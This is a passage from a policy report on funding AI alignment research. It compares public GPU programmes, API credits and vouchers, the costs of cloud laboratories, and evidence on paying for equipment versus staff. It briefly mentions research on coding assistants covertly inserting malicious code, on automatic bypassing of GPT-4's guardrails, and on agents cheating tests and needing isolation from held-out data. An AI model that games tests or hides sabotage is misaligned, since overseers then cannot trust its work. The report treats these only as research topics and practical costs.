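Credits last as long as the grant behind the project or, without such a grant, for 12 months, renewable a year at a time for up to five years. Researchers lose any unused credits at the end and can't transfer them to another project. In the largest tier, the panel can also cut the next award if a large balance goes unused. These rules prevent hoarding, but they also give researchers with credits left in the final week a reason to run experiments of little value, and agents would let them use up the balance in one evening with almost no effort.

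Large requests do fairly well. In one ACCESS round in late 2024, 90 projects shared nearly 1.6 billion CPU hours and more than 4 million GPU hours. The average project got 90% of what it asked for, and there was capacity left over (ACCESS, 2024). Alignment experiments mostly need GPUs, however, and that average combines CPU and GPU requests. The difference between the two can be large. In Canada's 2025 competition, projects received on average 84% of the general computing they requested but only 31% of the GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

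When the largest requests far exceed supply, ACCESS applies a formula that cuts large requests by more than small ones and favours projects with NSF grants. An alignment group funded by philanthropy would therefore have low priority. Since NSF issued a notice on research security in July 2025, ACCESS has excluded people without an institution, including independent researchers and retired and self-employed people.

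ACCESS counts 4,542 publications that cite it, or about one for every 13 people with an allocation. This is a poor measure of value for money, because many users are students on courses and nobody knows what the others would have published without free computing.

It is also unclear how long ACCESS will last. Its current awards are in their final year, according to its planning sheet. The agenda in ACCESS's *RP Forum Meeting* (2026), for a meeting of the centres that run the machines, included the questions of whether the centres had the guidance they needed for April 2027 and "What if the project ends and there is no next?"

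### NAIRR and its corporate donors

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot led by NSF. It offers machine time at federally supported centres, along with company donations such as cloud credits, API access and software.

According to NSF, NAIRR's initial call, with a deadline of 1 March 2024, prioritised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" ahead of areas such as healthcare and the environment. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis among the topics of the first projects. The current list of focus areas puts interpretability, security and trust in the same line as AI methods for scientific discovery, followed by five other areas.

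Some of the work is still close to alignment. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while appearing to work normally. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University will let researchers look at the computations inside large language models. This research requires access to a model's weights, so a public machine suits it much better than API credits.

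The companies' pledges, as NSF lists them, varied in size and purpose. NVIDIA promised $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change, not alignment. Later, according to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park gave a million hours on H100 processors, worth $2.5 million at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used.

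Donations on this scale can also stop. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026. The companies may have delivered what they promised, but applicants that month couldn't use the cloud service behind the programme's largest pledge.

### Demand for free GPU hours

Researchers asked NAIRR for nearly 100 million GPU hours in its first year, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had put the pilot's initial supply at about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. Requests were about 30 times this initial supply, but the true gap was smaller because a node usually contains several GPUs, companies added capacity during the year, and people who pay nothing for computing have little reason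 to ask for less than they might use.

The shortage looks milder when measured by approvals. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. That is over half, compared with 19% for NSF grants, although researchers may have received less machine time than they wanted. Antypas, who directed the office, also reported that researchers were using 80% of the resources donated by partners. The rest went unused despite the shortage, presumably because it wasn't what applicants needed.

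A full request is three pages long. At least two reviewers read it, a committee matches it to a machine or service, and the applicant hears back within three months. Setting up the account takes another one to three weeks. Smaller start-up projects, which can use one resource for up to three months, get an answer within two weeks. One lesson Antypas drew from the first year was that access may need to become faster and more interactive.

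Every company that provides resources to NAIRR has a representative on the matching committee. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide the request from the companies. Alignment researchers planning to expose a fault in a company's model would be wise to hide their requests, but they can't if they also want that company's credits.

NAIRR already has a way to handle requests for API credits. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a model request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to run a public data service for a year. Michael and Middelkoop label it "Excellent" and tell applicants to show their calculations. The request forecasts 50 million input tokens (fragments of text) a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. It gives the monthly cost as $1,335,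 but these figures come to $1,375. The error hardly matters for a service with steady traffic. The use of research agents is much harder to forecast, and a start-up project would be a sensible way to measure it before requesting more credits. At $4 per agent-hour, $16,000 would pay for 4,000 hours, not including any computing for experiments.

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led from San Diego with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). By then the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators. The award pays for a website, training, user support and coordination. At $7 million a year it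 could not also buy many processors, so NAIRR will still depend on machines that others fund and on donations from companies. Earlier in the year, senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, according to MeriTalk.

### Britain's four routes

Britain's AI Research Resource gives out time on supercomputers including Isambard-AI and Zenith. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the smallest award, and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists it with two others. UKRI also added a route for mid-sized projects (UKRI, 2025).

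| Route | Who can apply | GPU hours | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | Use within three months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to 20,000 | Use within three months |
| Innovator | Teams at universities, companies and other UK organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 | Full award only after the plan has proved feasible |
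| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas for science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Use within 6 or 12 months, under quotas |

Gateway awards, much like NAIRR's start-up projects, are meant for first-time users and for people who want to test their code before asking for more machine time. For Innovator awards, the next step up, UKRI expects applicants to have used a smaller award already, and otherwise treats their first month as a trial. A similar trial would suit agent-heavy applications to the Alignment Project.

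The Innovator route is also testing distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This could help with the large number of AI-assisted applications, since the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. But some applicants may review poorly or have an AI read the proposals for them.

The largest route would suit alignment researchers less well. It has up to 8 million GPU hours, according to the UK government, which is enough for only five projects of the maximum size. The named priority areas include materials, nuclear fusion and medical research but not alignment, though a project built around research agents might qualify as "AI-driven research". The quotas are meant to keep usage predictable and fair, but agents tend to work in bursts. Anthropic's nine agents did all their work in five days, and a quota that spread their computing over six months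 would have left them waiting most of the time.

Neither the Gateway nor the Rapid Access route provides any money. A conventional project has to find a researcher's salary elsewhere, and an agent-heavy one also has to find money for agents, which can be the larger sum. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, the agents working on one alignment failure used roughly 75 GPU hours for training and $960 of Claude usage. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours, worth about $25,000 at $2.50 an hour, would cover the training for about 133 such runs, but the agents would cost about $128,000. A group without a large API budget would have to leave most of the award unused or use it for bigger models, where each experiment takes far more computing.

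### A cluster only for safety research

The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, runs a much smaller programme only for safety research. It lends out a cluster of 256 A100 processors for free, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Running day and night, the processors would supply about 2.2 million GPU hours a year, more than a quarter of Britain's 8 million, though the A100 is older and slower than the chips in Isambard-AI.

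Safety researchers using this cluster don't have to compete with fusion or cancer research for machine time or live in a particular country. The professors listed by the Center for AI Safety work at universities including Stanford, Tübingen in Germany and KAIST in South Korea. One of the resulting papers showed that researchers could automatically bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, might have been reluctant to donate computing credits for that research.

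The charity still has to ration its machines because capacity is limited. It reserves them mainly for professors and has posted a notice on the application form that it is not accepting applications. A newcomer from another field, the kind of person the Alignment Project wanted to attract, would have had a better chance submitting a one-page request to ACCESS.

### Who benefits, and what wears out

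Sharing should make computing cheaper, because a centre that buys hundreds of processors at once and keeps them busy should pay less per hour than a laboratory that rents eight for a month. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, since the programmes give out hours without putting a price on them.

The evidence on whether these programmes widen access is mixed. ACCESS has reached 2,082 institutions, many of which could not have bought a supercomputer. But according to OpenMined, 69% of NAIRR's requests came from the universities that do the most research, 22% from other institutions and 5% from non-profits. Free machine time helps organisations that already have staff with the time to apply for it and the skill to use it, so small alignment non-profits may need a technician as much as GPUs.

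Public machines also age. Of the roughly 3,100 GPUs that Dahan and colleagues list at federally supported centres, more than a quarter are V100s or RTX 5000s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 and 2018. Some current methods don't run on such chips. For example, one sample request in Michael and Middelkoop's guide specifies newer processors because the applicant's models use flash attention, a technique for running language models faster. Old machines cost money to keep, too. NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center $999,999 to run Neocortex, a specialised AI computer, until May 2027. A public centre has to justify the machines it already owns, whereas a university that rents from a cloud company can switch to a better chip when its contract ends.

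### Agents on a public machine

The strongest commercial models can't run on a public cluster, because the companies don't release the weights. A project can still use one as an agent that runs on the company's computers, paid for with API credits, and sends its experiments to the public machine. ACCESS has begun to prepare for this. Since March 2026, AI assistants such as Claude have been able to connect to its services to check whether a machine is working, search for software and explore allocations, according to ACCESS's *Announcements* (2026).

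Under this arrangement, a group may have to apply twice, on different timetables. Its API credits could expire while it waits three months for GPUs. A funder that supports agent-heavy work should award API credits and GPU time together, starting on the same day.

Queues are a worse problem for agents than for people, because a postdoc can submit an experiment in the evening and read the result the next morning. Chen and colleagues' five agents made roughly 150 attempts in 48 hours, or one per agent every 1.6 hours. If each attempt had waited four more hours for a free processor, the agents would have made about 43 in the same time.

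The centre could avoid the queue by reserving five processors for the whole 48 hours, or 240 GPU hours. The agents would use only about 75 of those hours for training. Unless other people's jobs filled the gaps, the processors would sit idle for up to two-thirds of the time, at a cost of around $400. That is less than half the cost of the agents, so the waste would be worth accepting, though centres that take pride in keeping their machines full may disagree.

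ACCESS's review criteria would also need a small change. Reviewers ask whether the supporting grant provides enough people to complete the work. One researcher with fifty agents might fail that test despite being able to complete it. For such projects, reviewers would need to ask instead whether the researcher can check what the agents produce.

A public machine can also run the agents if they use models with downloadable weights. These models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. But NAIRR can take three months to decide on a full request, so a group that waits for commercial credits could lose much of the advantage of a stronger model.

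Both of Anthropic's alignment experiments used Claude, so they don't show how an open model would have performed. A funder could find out quite cheaply by repeating the August study on one or two failures, using an open model as the agent.

### Machines, credits or vouchers

A public funder with $1 million to spend on agent time for alignment research could run open models on public machines, buy API credits in bulk from one company, or give researchers vouchers to spend with a supplier of their choice.

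At $2.50 an hour, $1 million pays for 400,000 GPU hours. If the open model needs a server with eight GPUs, that is 50,000 server-hours at $20 each. One server can run several agents at once, so if a commercial agent-hour costs $4, the server breaks even at an average of five agents. With an average of ten, the funder would get 500,000 agent-hours, twice as many as the same money would buy in credits. With two, it would get 100,000. The largest open models may need two servers, which would double the break-even point. This assumes that an hour of the open model's work is as good as an hour of the commercial model's, which is unlikely for the hardest tasks.

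The funder should therefore run one shared service for all its grantees rather than give each group a server that sits idle between experiments. The service would also let researchers examine the agent's internal workings, and let another team repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model, when a company might have withdrawn its own. But each GPU that runs agents is one fewer for experiments, and GPUs are the public programmes' scarcest resource.

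Bulk credits are the simplest choice. They give the funder immediate access to the strongest public models without needing a machine room. The funder gets 250,000 agent-hours at the list price, and would get 312,500 with a 20% volume discount. It could also hold the credits centrally and move them from stalled groups to ones making progress, which is impossible once each university has bought its own.

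The discount means depending on one company, as with the credits that companies donate to the Alignment Project. If a rival releases a much better model in month three, the grantees can't use it. A careful buyer would insist on access to the company's future models and on a refund for unused credits.

Vouchers avoid that dependence. ACCESS credits already work in much the same way, since researchers can spend them on whichever machine suits the work. Microsoft gave NAIRR up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, but researchers could spend those only with Microsoft, on drug discovery, new materials or chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. With a voucher not tied to one company, a group could run its agents on one company's model and repeat the main result on another's.

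The funder would probably get smaller discounts, because it couldn't promise any supplier a fixed volume. It would also have to approve suppliers and make sure nobody resold vouchers. ACCESS's rules would help, particularly the ban on transfers between projects and the release of the second half of an allocation after a short report.

For most alignment projects, vouchers seem the best of the three, provided that researchers can spend them on machine time as well as on agents. Few groups can predict how much of each they will need, because the balance depends heavily on the size of the model under study. A group with one voucher for both could work out the right split as it went along. Public machines with open models would still be better for interpretability and for experiments that others must be able to repeat exactly.

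A voucher is of little use if every supplier is full. ACCESS lets a centre refuse to exchange credits for time on its machine when the machine is too busy, and a researcher with valid credits then has to use another machine or wait. A funder that issued vouchers for GPU time would need to reserve some capacity first and pay for it whether or not researchers used it.

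## Automated laboratories and their running costs

Chemists and biologists automated routine experiments before alignment researchers did. In a cloud laboratory, robots run experiments that researchers order over the internet. Carnegie Mellon University built one with its own money, and in 2026 NSF began funding a national network of them. Such laboratories can cost millions of dollars a year to run, even if researchers order very few experiments.

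### From an online order to returned data

A researcher at Carnegie Mellon first writes the experiment as computer code and sends it to the laboratory online, then mails the samples or leaves them at a drop-off point on campus. The code controls the robots, and a small team of technicians oversees them. Sensors record conditions such as temperature and humidity, and the researcher receives the data online, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023). Other users can run the same code to check a result, or change a few lines to try a variation.

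In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and software chooses the next one. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, so the work can continue all night.

Having to write code deters some scientists. Gabriel Gomes, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon, worried that his colleagues in chemistry and biology wouldn't use the new laboratory. He explains in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* that he created Coscientist, an agent based on large language models, so that chemists could give instructions in plain English. Boston University (2026), which has its own cloud laboratory, is aiming for something similar. A researcher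 might ask what would happen if they added a particular gene to a bacterium, and the system would design a test that meets safety guidelines. The researcher would then click a button to run it.

### Carnegie Mellon's $40 million laboratory

Carnegie Mellon announced its laboratory in 2021, as part of a $250 million investment in science facilities (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021). Its partner was Emerald Cloud Lab, a company founded by two Carnegie Mellon graduates. Castellanos (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the university would pay for construction and expected to finish by the summer of 2022. The laboratory opened in spring 2024, according to *A new frontier of science* (2024), a presentation on how the university's libraries were helping researchers use it.

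The plan was for more than 200 instruments in 16,000 square feet, at a cost of $40 million. Gomes puts the cost of the equipment at $50 million. The university would own the building and the instruments, while Emerald would license its software and its technicians would run the lab for the first few years. Rebecca Doerge, the dean in charge, expected the lab to cost about $3.5 million a year to operate.

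The main attraction was that researchers would share equipment. The university would no longer have to equip a laboratory for every professor, and a researcher could ask a funder for time in the cloud laboratory instead of a $200,000 instrument. Before the laboratory opened, Emerald, which sells the system, projected that research productivity could rise more than sevenfold. Even so, it expected the number of papers only to double.

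Carnegie Mellon's staff had a head start because they had been training on Emerald's own laboratory since late 2019, and some had taught classes with it during the pandemic. But companies had been the main users of such laboratories, and according to *A new frontier of science*, a university still had to work out how to open up a closed system, train its users, and write suitable policies and funding rules. These tasks take staff time, which is easy to leave out of a budget for robots.

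NSF has since chosen Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry as one of the laboratories in the new network, with up to $20 million over four years for automated research, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*.

### What one experiment costs

The cost of an experiment in an automated laboratory depends heavily on how many others the laboratory runs that year:

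cost per experiment = (annual fixed cost ÷ experiments per year) + materials and labour for that experiment

Carnegie Mellon's forecast of $3.5 million a year can serve as the fixed cost, though some of it probably pays for materials. If the university also spreads the original $40 million over ten years, the fixed cost rises to $7.5 million a year. The table includes another $150 of materials and labour for each experiment. The $150, the ten years and the numbers of experiments are illustrative.

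| Experiments per year | Cost of each, with running costs only | Cost of each, with building and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about 3 a day) | $3,650 | $7,650 |
| 5,000 (about 14 a day) | $850 | $1,650 |
| 25,000 (about 68 a day) | $290 | $450 |

The laboratory's running costs are $7.25 million in its busiest year. In its quietest year it does 4% as much work, but running costs fall only by about half, to $3.65 million.

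Boston University's laboratory ran 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic. If a laboratory with Carnegie Mellon's running costs kept up that rate all year, it would run 2.2 million tests at $1.60 each. But those tests all followed the same procedure. Researchers want many different experiments, each with its own code and preparation, so a research laboratory is unlikely to run nearly as many.

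Charging users the full cost can reduce use further when it is already low. At 1,000 experiments a year, the laboratory would have to charge $3,650 for each one. Some users would go elsewhere, and the price for the rest would have to rise again. If a funder paid the fixed cost, users would pay only the remaining $150 per experiment and more of them would probably come, but the funder would carry the risk that they didn't.

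Carnegie Mellon planned to keep 80% of the capacity for its own people and their collaborators, and to rent the rest to local start-ups. Doerge hoped the rent would bring in a profit within four years. If 200 instruments ran day and night, the $3.5 million would come to about $2 per instrument-hour. The university would need to rent out every hour of the start-ups' 20% at an average of $10 to cover the full $3.5 million. If the start-ups rented only a quarter of those hours, it would need to charge $40.

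### NSF's network of 20 laboratories

NSF's programme pays many of these fixed costs directly. NSF's *Test Bed* (2025) invited proposals for "programmable cloud laboratories", which outside researchers can use remotely to run experiments they design. NSF planned to spend $100 million on at most six laboratories. In 2026 it funded 20, for $380 million, and the Astera Institute, a philanthropy that promotes open science, is adding more than $20 million, according to NSF. The average award is $19 million over four years, just below the $20 million limit.

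A laboratory can spend the money on operators, maintenance, materials, and staff who help users with their experiments and data. It can also buy some new instruments if it justifies them, but NSF won't pay for buildings or utilities. Only organisations that already had a shared instrument facility or something similar could apply. That rule probably saved a good deal of time, since Carnegie Mellon's laboratory opened almost two years later than first planned.

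NSF also required applicants to list the hours each instrument would be available, estimate how many people were likely to use the laboratory, and say how demand would change over time. The winners must hold workshops to recruit new users, including people from institutions with few resources. NSF releases the money a year at a time, depending partly on progress, so it can stop funding a laboratory that nobody uses.

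The timetable leaves little time to build demand from paying users. Scientists on the original team use the laboratory first, and it has up to two years to prepare for outside users. Most outside users arrive in the third and fourth years, and then the award ends. NSF made financial viability after the award a key criterion in choosing the winners.

A laboratory that runs 5,000 experiments in its last funded year would have to charge $950 per experiment to replace the average award of $4.75 million a year. Many users would need grants to pay that, and the money might well come from NSF again.

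Twenty laboratories also need more than three times as many users as six. They specialise in different fields, from biotechnology to metals and electronics, so a busy one can't easily pass extra work to an idle one. Common standards should help a little by letting a study move between laboratories with different equipment. The awards are only months old, and the laboratories have up to a year from the project's start to open a first version to users.

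### Which tasks vanished and which grew

Robots have taken over much of the handling of materials. At Boston University they move liquids between containers, and at the A-Lab they prepare, heat and measure powders. AI models are also taking over some record-keeping. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company where robots have replaced laboratory benches. Reshma Shetty, one of its founders, recalled her surprise the first time she saw a notebook entry that an AI model had written.

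Maintenance work has grown. According to Tradeline, the A-Lab's robots never make human errors such as mixing up samples, but the whole sequence stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on.

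People at the A-Lab now spend their time refining the machines, setting the direction of research and deciding what to test. Sisson reports that the laboratory works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so there is much more to check. If a researcher ran two experiments a day and spent ten minutes checking each, the laboratory would run 200 a day, and the same checks would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for four people.

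The A-Lab has already had problems working at that speed. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. People still had to establish what the robots had made.

NSF's budget rules suggest a similar change in staffing, since they allow for operators, technical staff to support users, and specialists in data and AI. Every proposal also needed a senior investigator with expertise in data management and AI. Some of these newer jobs may in turn need fewer people. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement*, engineers currently program each robot and instrument by hand. A project funded by the Department of Energy aims to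 have AI agents write those instructions and test them on a virtual copy of the laboratory.

These accounts cover individual laboratories and don't give staff numbers from before and after automation, so they can't show whether automation reduces total staff. They do suggest that a funder who budgets for robots shouldn't assume that the salaries will disappear.

Training is another reason to keep some people doing experiments by hand. Carnegie Mellon planned to keep some traditional laboratories, though fewer, because Doerge thought every student should experience the frustration of getting an experiment wrong and working out why. Someone who has only ordered experiments online may find it harder to spot a bad result. Alignment researchers who start their careers directing AI agents could have the same difficulty.

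### How a cheap sensor changed research topics

Automation can also affect which questions researchers choose. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) studied the Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that Microsoft released in November 2010. It cost about $150, much less than a cloud laboratory. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which let researchers automate part of their work on motion sensing.

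The researchers hadn't known this was coming, so they couldn't have changed their plans in advance, which makes it easier to attribute later changes to the device. Furman and Teodoridis compared what computer scientists and electrical engineers published before and after its arrival. They used topic modelling, which groups papers by the words they contain, to measure how far each researcher had moved from earlier subjects.

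Researchers produced more after the Kinect arrived, and their topics became more varied and further from their previous work. The effects were stronger among people who had not worked on motion sensing before. This is encouraging for a fund like the Alignment Project, which wanted to attract newcomers. If AI agents have the same effect, they may help a mathematician or an economist try an alignment problem without first spending a year learning to run experiments.

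Unlike the Kinect, which automated one task, agents can also choose a method and write up the results, even for someone who doesn't know the field well enough to see when the results are wrong. A laboratory could buy a Kinect for $150 and start work with little other equipment. Agents are nearly as cheap to try, but using them for serious research costs much more.

### The fixed costs around AI agents

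Researchers rent agents by the hour, so a group that stops using them for a month pays nothing. Carnegie Mellon's forecast for its automated laboratory comes to almost $300,000 a month, even if nobody orders an experiment. Agents are much safer financially for a funder than robots, because a project that uses agents can stop spending if it fails early.

Supporting the agents, however, costs money all year. Someone has to build the tests, prevent the agents from accessing the held-out data, isolate the code they write and record what they do. The $18,000 for Anthropic's April experiment did not include the salaries of the people who built its tests.

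As an illustration, suppose a group employs two engineers for this work, at $200,000 a year each including benefits, and spends $100,000 a year on secure systems and monitoring. Its fixed cost would be $500,000 a year. The table adds this fixed cost to the $22 per agent-hour from the April experiment. The $22 includes experiment compute.

| Agent-hours per year | Fixed cost per agent-hour | Total per agent-hour |
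|---|---|---|
| 800 (one run the size of April's) | $625 | $647 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $72 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $27 |

At the lowest level of use, an agent-hour costs more than four times the $150 that Anthropic paid its human researchers. A comparison based on $22 is therefore fair only for a group that already has the tests and systems, or can borrow them. Few groups would hire two engineers for a single run. A postdoc would more likely build a rough version in a few weeks, which hides the cost in a salary and may produce a test that agents can easily cheat.

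Sharing should save even more here than it does with robots. An instrument can process only so many samples a day, but any number of groups can use copies of the same software. If ten groups each spent $500,000 a year, they would spend $5 million in total, while one shared service with four engineers and $300,000 of systems would cost $1.1 million. The service would still need regular maintenance, since tests go out of date when agents learn to exploit them or when new models solve them easily.

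Ordinary project grants are a poor way to pay for such a service. Ten grantees would each have to justify a fraction of an engineer's salary, and the service would lose part of its income whenever a grant ended. Overhead could fill the gap at some American universities, but British universities receive no overhead on API credits.

A funder could instead copy much of NSF's approach. It could choose a few groups that already run good test environments, pay for their engineers and user support for four years, and release each year's money only if other researchers were using the service. Grantees would pay only for their own agents and experiment compute. Most outside users would not have to wait until the third year, because a group can open a software environment much faster than a robotic laboratory.

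NSF's requirement that laboratories plan to support themselves after their funding ends would suit safety research less well. AI companies are the customers best able to pay for a testing service, and a service that depended on their fees would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. A public funder that wanted independent tests should probably expect to keep paying for them.

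## Evidence on funding equipment versus people

To judge whether money would achieve more spent on machines or on salaries, a funder needs to know more than what the machines cost to run. Economists have approached this question by studying scientists who suddenly lost colleagues or equipment, and scientists who received unusually generous support. None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their results to alignment research is an inference.

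### Departments that lost scientists or buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separates the effects of staff and equipment by using two shocks that university departments had not chosen. Comparing well-staffed departments with well-equipped ones would reveal little, because a good department tends to attract both. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some departments lost many of their staff and others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed the facilities of some departments and spared others.

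Dismissing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while bombing that destroyed 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals, and losing star scientists did the most damage.

These figures compare equal percentages, but a funder has to compare equal sums of money. If a department spent four times as much on scientists as on facilities, a pound spent on either would have had the same short-run effect. The lasting damage from losing scientists is stronger evidence for funding people, though it may partly reflect the circumstances. A government that drives out a whole group of scientists also removes many of their possible replacements, whereas a project that loses one postdoc in ordinary times can advertise the job.

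Science has also become more dependent on expensive machines. A mathematician in the 1930s could keep working in a borrowed room, but an alignment researcher who trains models can do little without processors.

### Laboratories after fires and floods

Equipment looks more important in a study of individual scientists. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, searched news archives and official records for fires, floods, break-ins and other events that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012. They left out events that killed or injured scientists, and surveyed about 16,000 researchers for more details. This gave them 102 events and 244 heads of damaged laboratories, and they matched each head to a similar scientist at another institution.

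The affected scientists published 16% less than their counterparts, or 18% less after weighting each paper by its journal's impact. Twenty years later they still hadn't caught up. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories were undamaged had no measurable drop in output, and neither did those with less than $100,000 of damage. The affected scientists also published fewer papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, but no fewer as first author. This suggests that the cause was the lost equipment rather than the distress of the event.

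The kind of equipment made a big difference. A laboratory can buy generic equipment from a supplier, but scientists build up specialised equipment themselves for one line of research, such as home-made instruments or specially bred animals. For example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken one scientist 14 years to develop. The table converts Baruffaldi and Gaessler's estimates into percentages.

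| What the scientist lost | Average change in impact-weighted publications |
|---|---|
| Only generic equipment | −6%, which could be chance |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24% |
| Specialised equipment, in a newer laboratory | −33% |
| Specialised equipment, in an older laboratory | −16% |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, in the oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

Scientists in the last row probably gained because insurance or their university replaced old machines with new ones. This subgroup is small, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The other comparisons also need some care, because scientists in older laboratories differ in seniority and funding, and most of those who lost specialised equipment also lost generic equipment.

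The study also helps explain why scientists stay with a topic after its best days are over. In its model, a scientist changes topic only if

new topic's productivity > old topic's productivity × ((θK + G) ÷ G)^(β + 1)

Suppose the stock of specialised equipment (K) is five times the stock of generic equipment (G), equipment goes out of date at 10% a year (θ), and β, which measures how strongly output depends on specialised equipment, is 0.5. A new topic has to be 84% more productive before a move is worthwhile. If a fire destroys all the specialised equipment, a move to any more productive topic is worthwhile. In the data, scientists in older laboratories who lost specialised equipment changed direction the most.

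Baruffaldi and Gaessler see no conflict with Waldinger, because a department can rebuild or hire somebody new, while an individual can't get back the years spent on a particular instrument.

For an alignment group, processors and API credits are generic equipment. Its own benchmarks, its records of how agents have cheated, and any models it has trained to misbehave for study are closer to specialised equipment, because someone spent months making them. A funder can't order these from a supplier, but it can pay for the time to make them and require grantees to share copies, which is much easier with software than with fruit flies. Old benchmarks could still hold a group back, because researchers who have spent two years on a test for one kind of deception have a strong reason to keep using it after models have learned to pass it.

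### Funding scientists instead of projects

The terms of a grant may matter as much as what it buys. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, funds scientists instead of projects, usually for at least five years. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. The NIH's standard R01 grant funds a defined project, typically for three to five years, and reviewers are much less forgiving at renewal.

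Mario Capecchi's case shows the difference most clearly. Capecchi, a geneticist, applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that grew out of it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

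Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. They dropped people with no good match and weighted the rest to make the groups alike. Their preferred estimate is that an appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39% and publications among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also moved further from their old subjects and had more failures, with 35% more papers that ranked below the least cited of their earlier work. Their output didn't exceed that of the prize winners until four or five years after the appointment.

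The Hughes institute picked its scientists for their promise, so some of them might have done as well without its funding. They also had more money than scientists on NIH grants and published no more papers per dollar. The study is good evidence that patient funding encourages risky work, at least among elite scientists, but weaker evidence that it is cheap.

A grant of this kind would help agent-heavy research by letting the researcher move money between postdocs, agents and processors as prices changed, without asking permission. But the Alignment Project's usual term of 6 to 24 months would be far too short to produce the effect that Azoulay and colleagues measured, unless agents greatly speed up the work. If the second payment of a staged grant depends on early success, applicants will choose problems they are confident of solving. A funder could instead release that payment to any group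 that had tested its idea properly, even if the idea turned out to be wrong.

### When more money mostly raises pay

A funder that pays for people may not get many more researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, started from the fact that most research spending goes to salaries. Training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, the number of scientists hardly changes and employers bid up the pay of existing ones.

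Goolsbee tested this with American wage survey data from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Much federal research money went to defence in that period. Pay rose for aeronautical and electrical engineers, whom defence projects needed, but not for mining or civil engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also had to pay more for the same engineers, so they could afford less research of their own.

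More recent evidence suggests that supply has become even less responsive. *Defensive Hiring* links American patents from 1970–2019 to the stock-market value of the inventions. When the average patent in a field became 1% more valuable, the number of inventors in that field rose by only 0.14%. The figure was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards.

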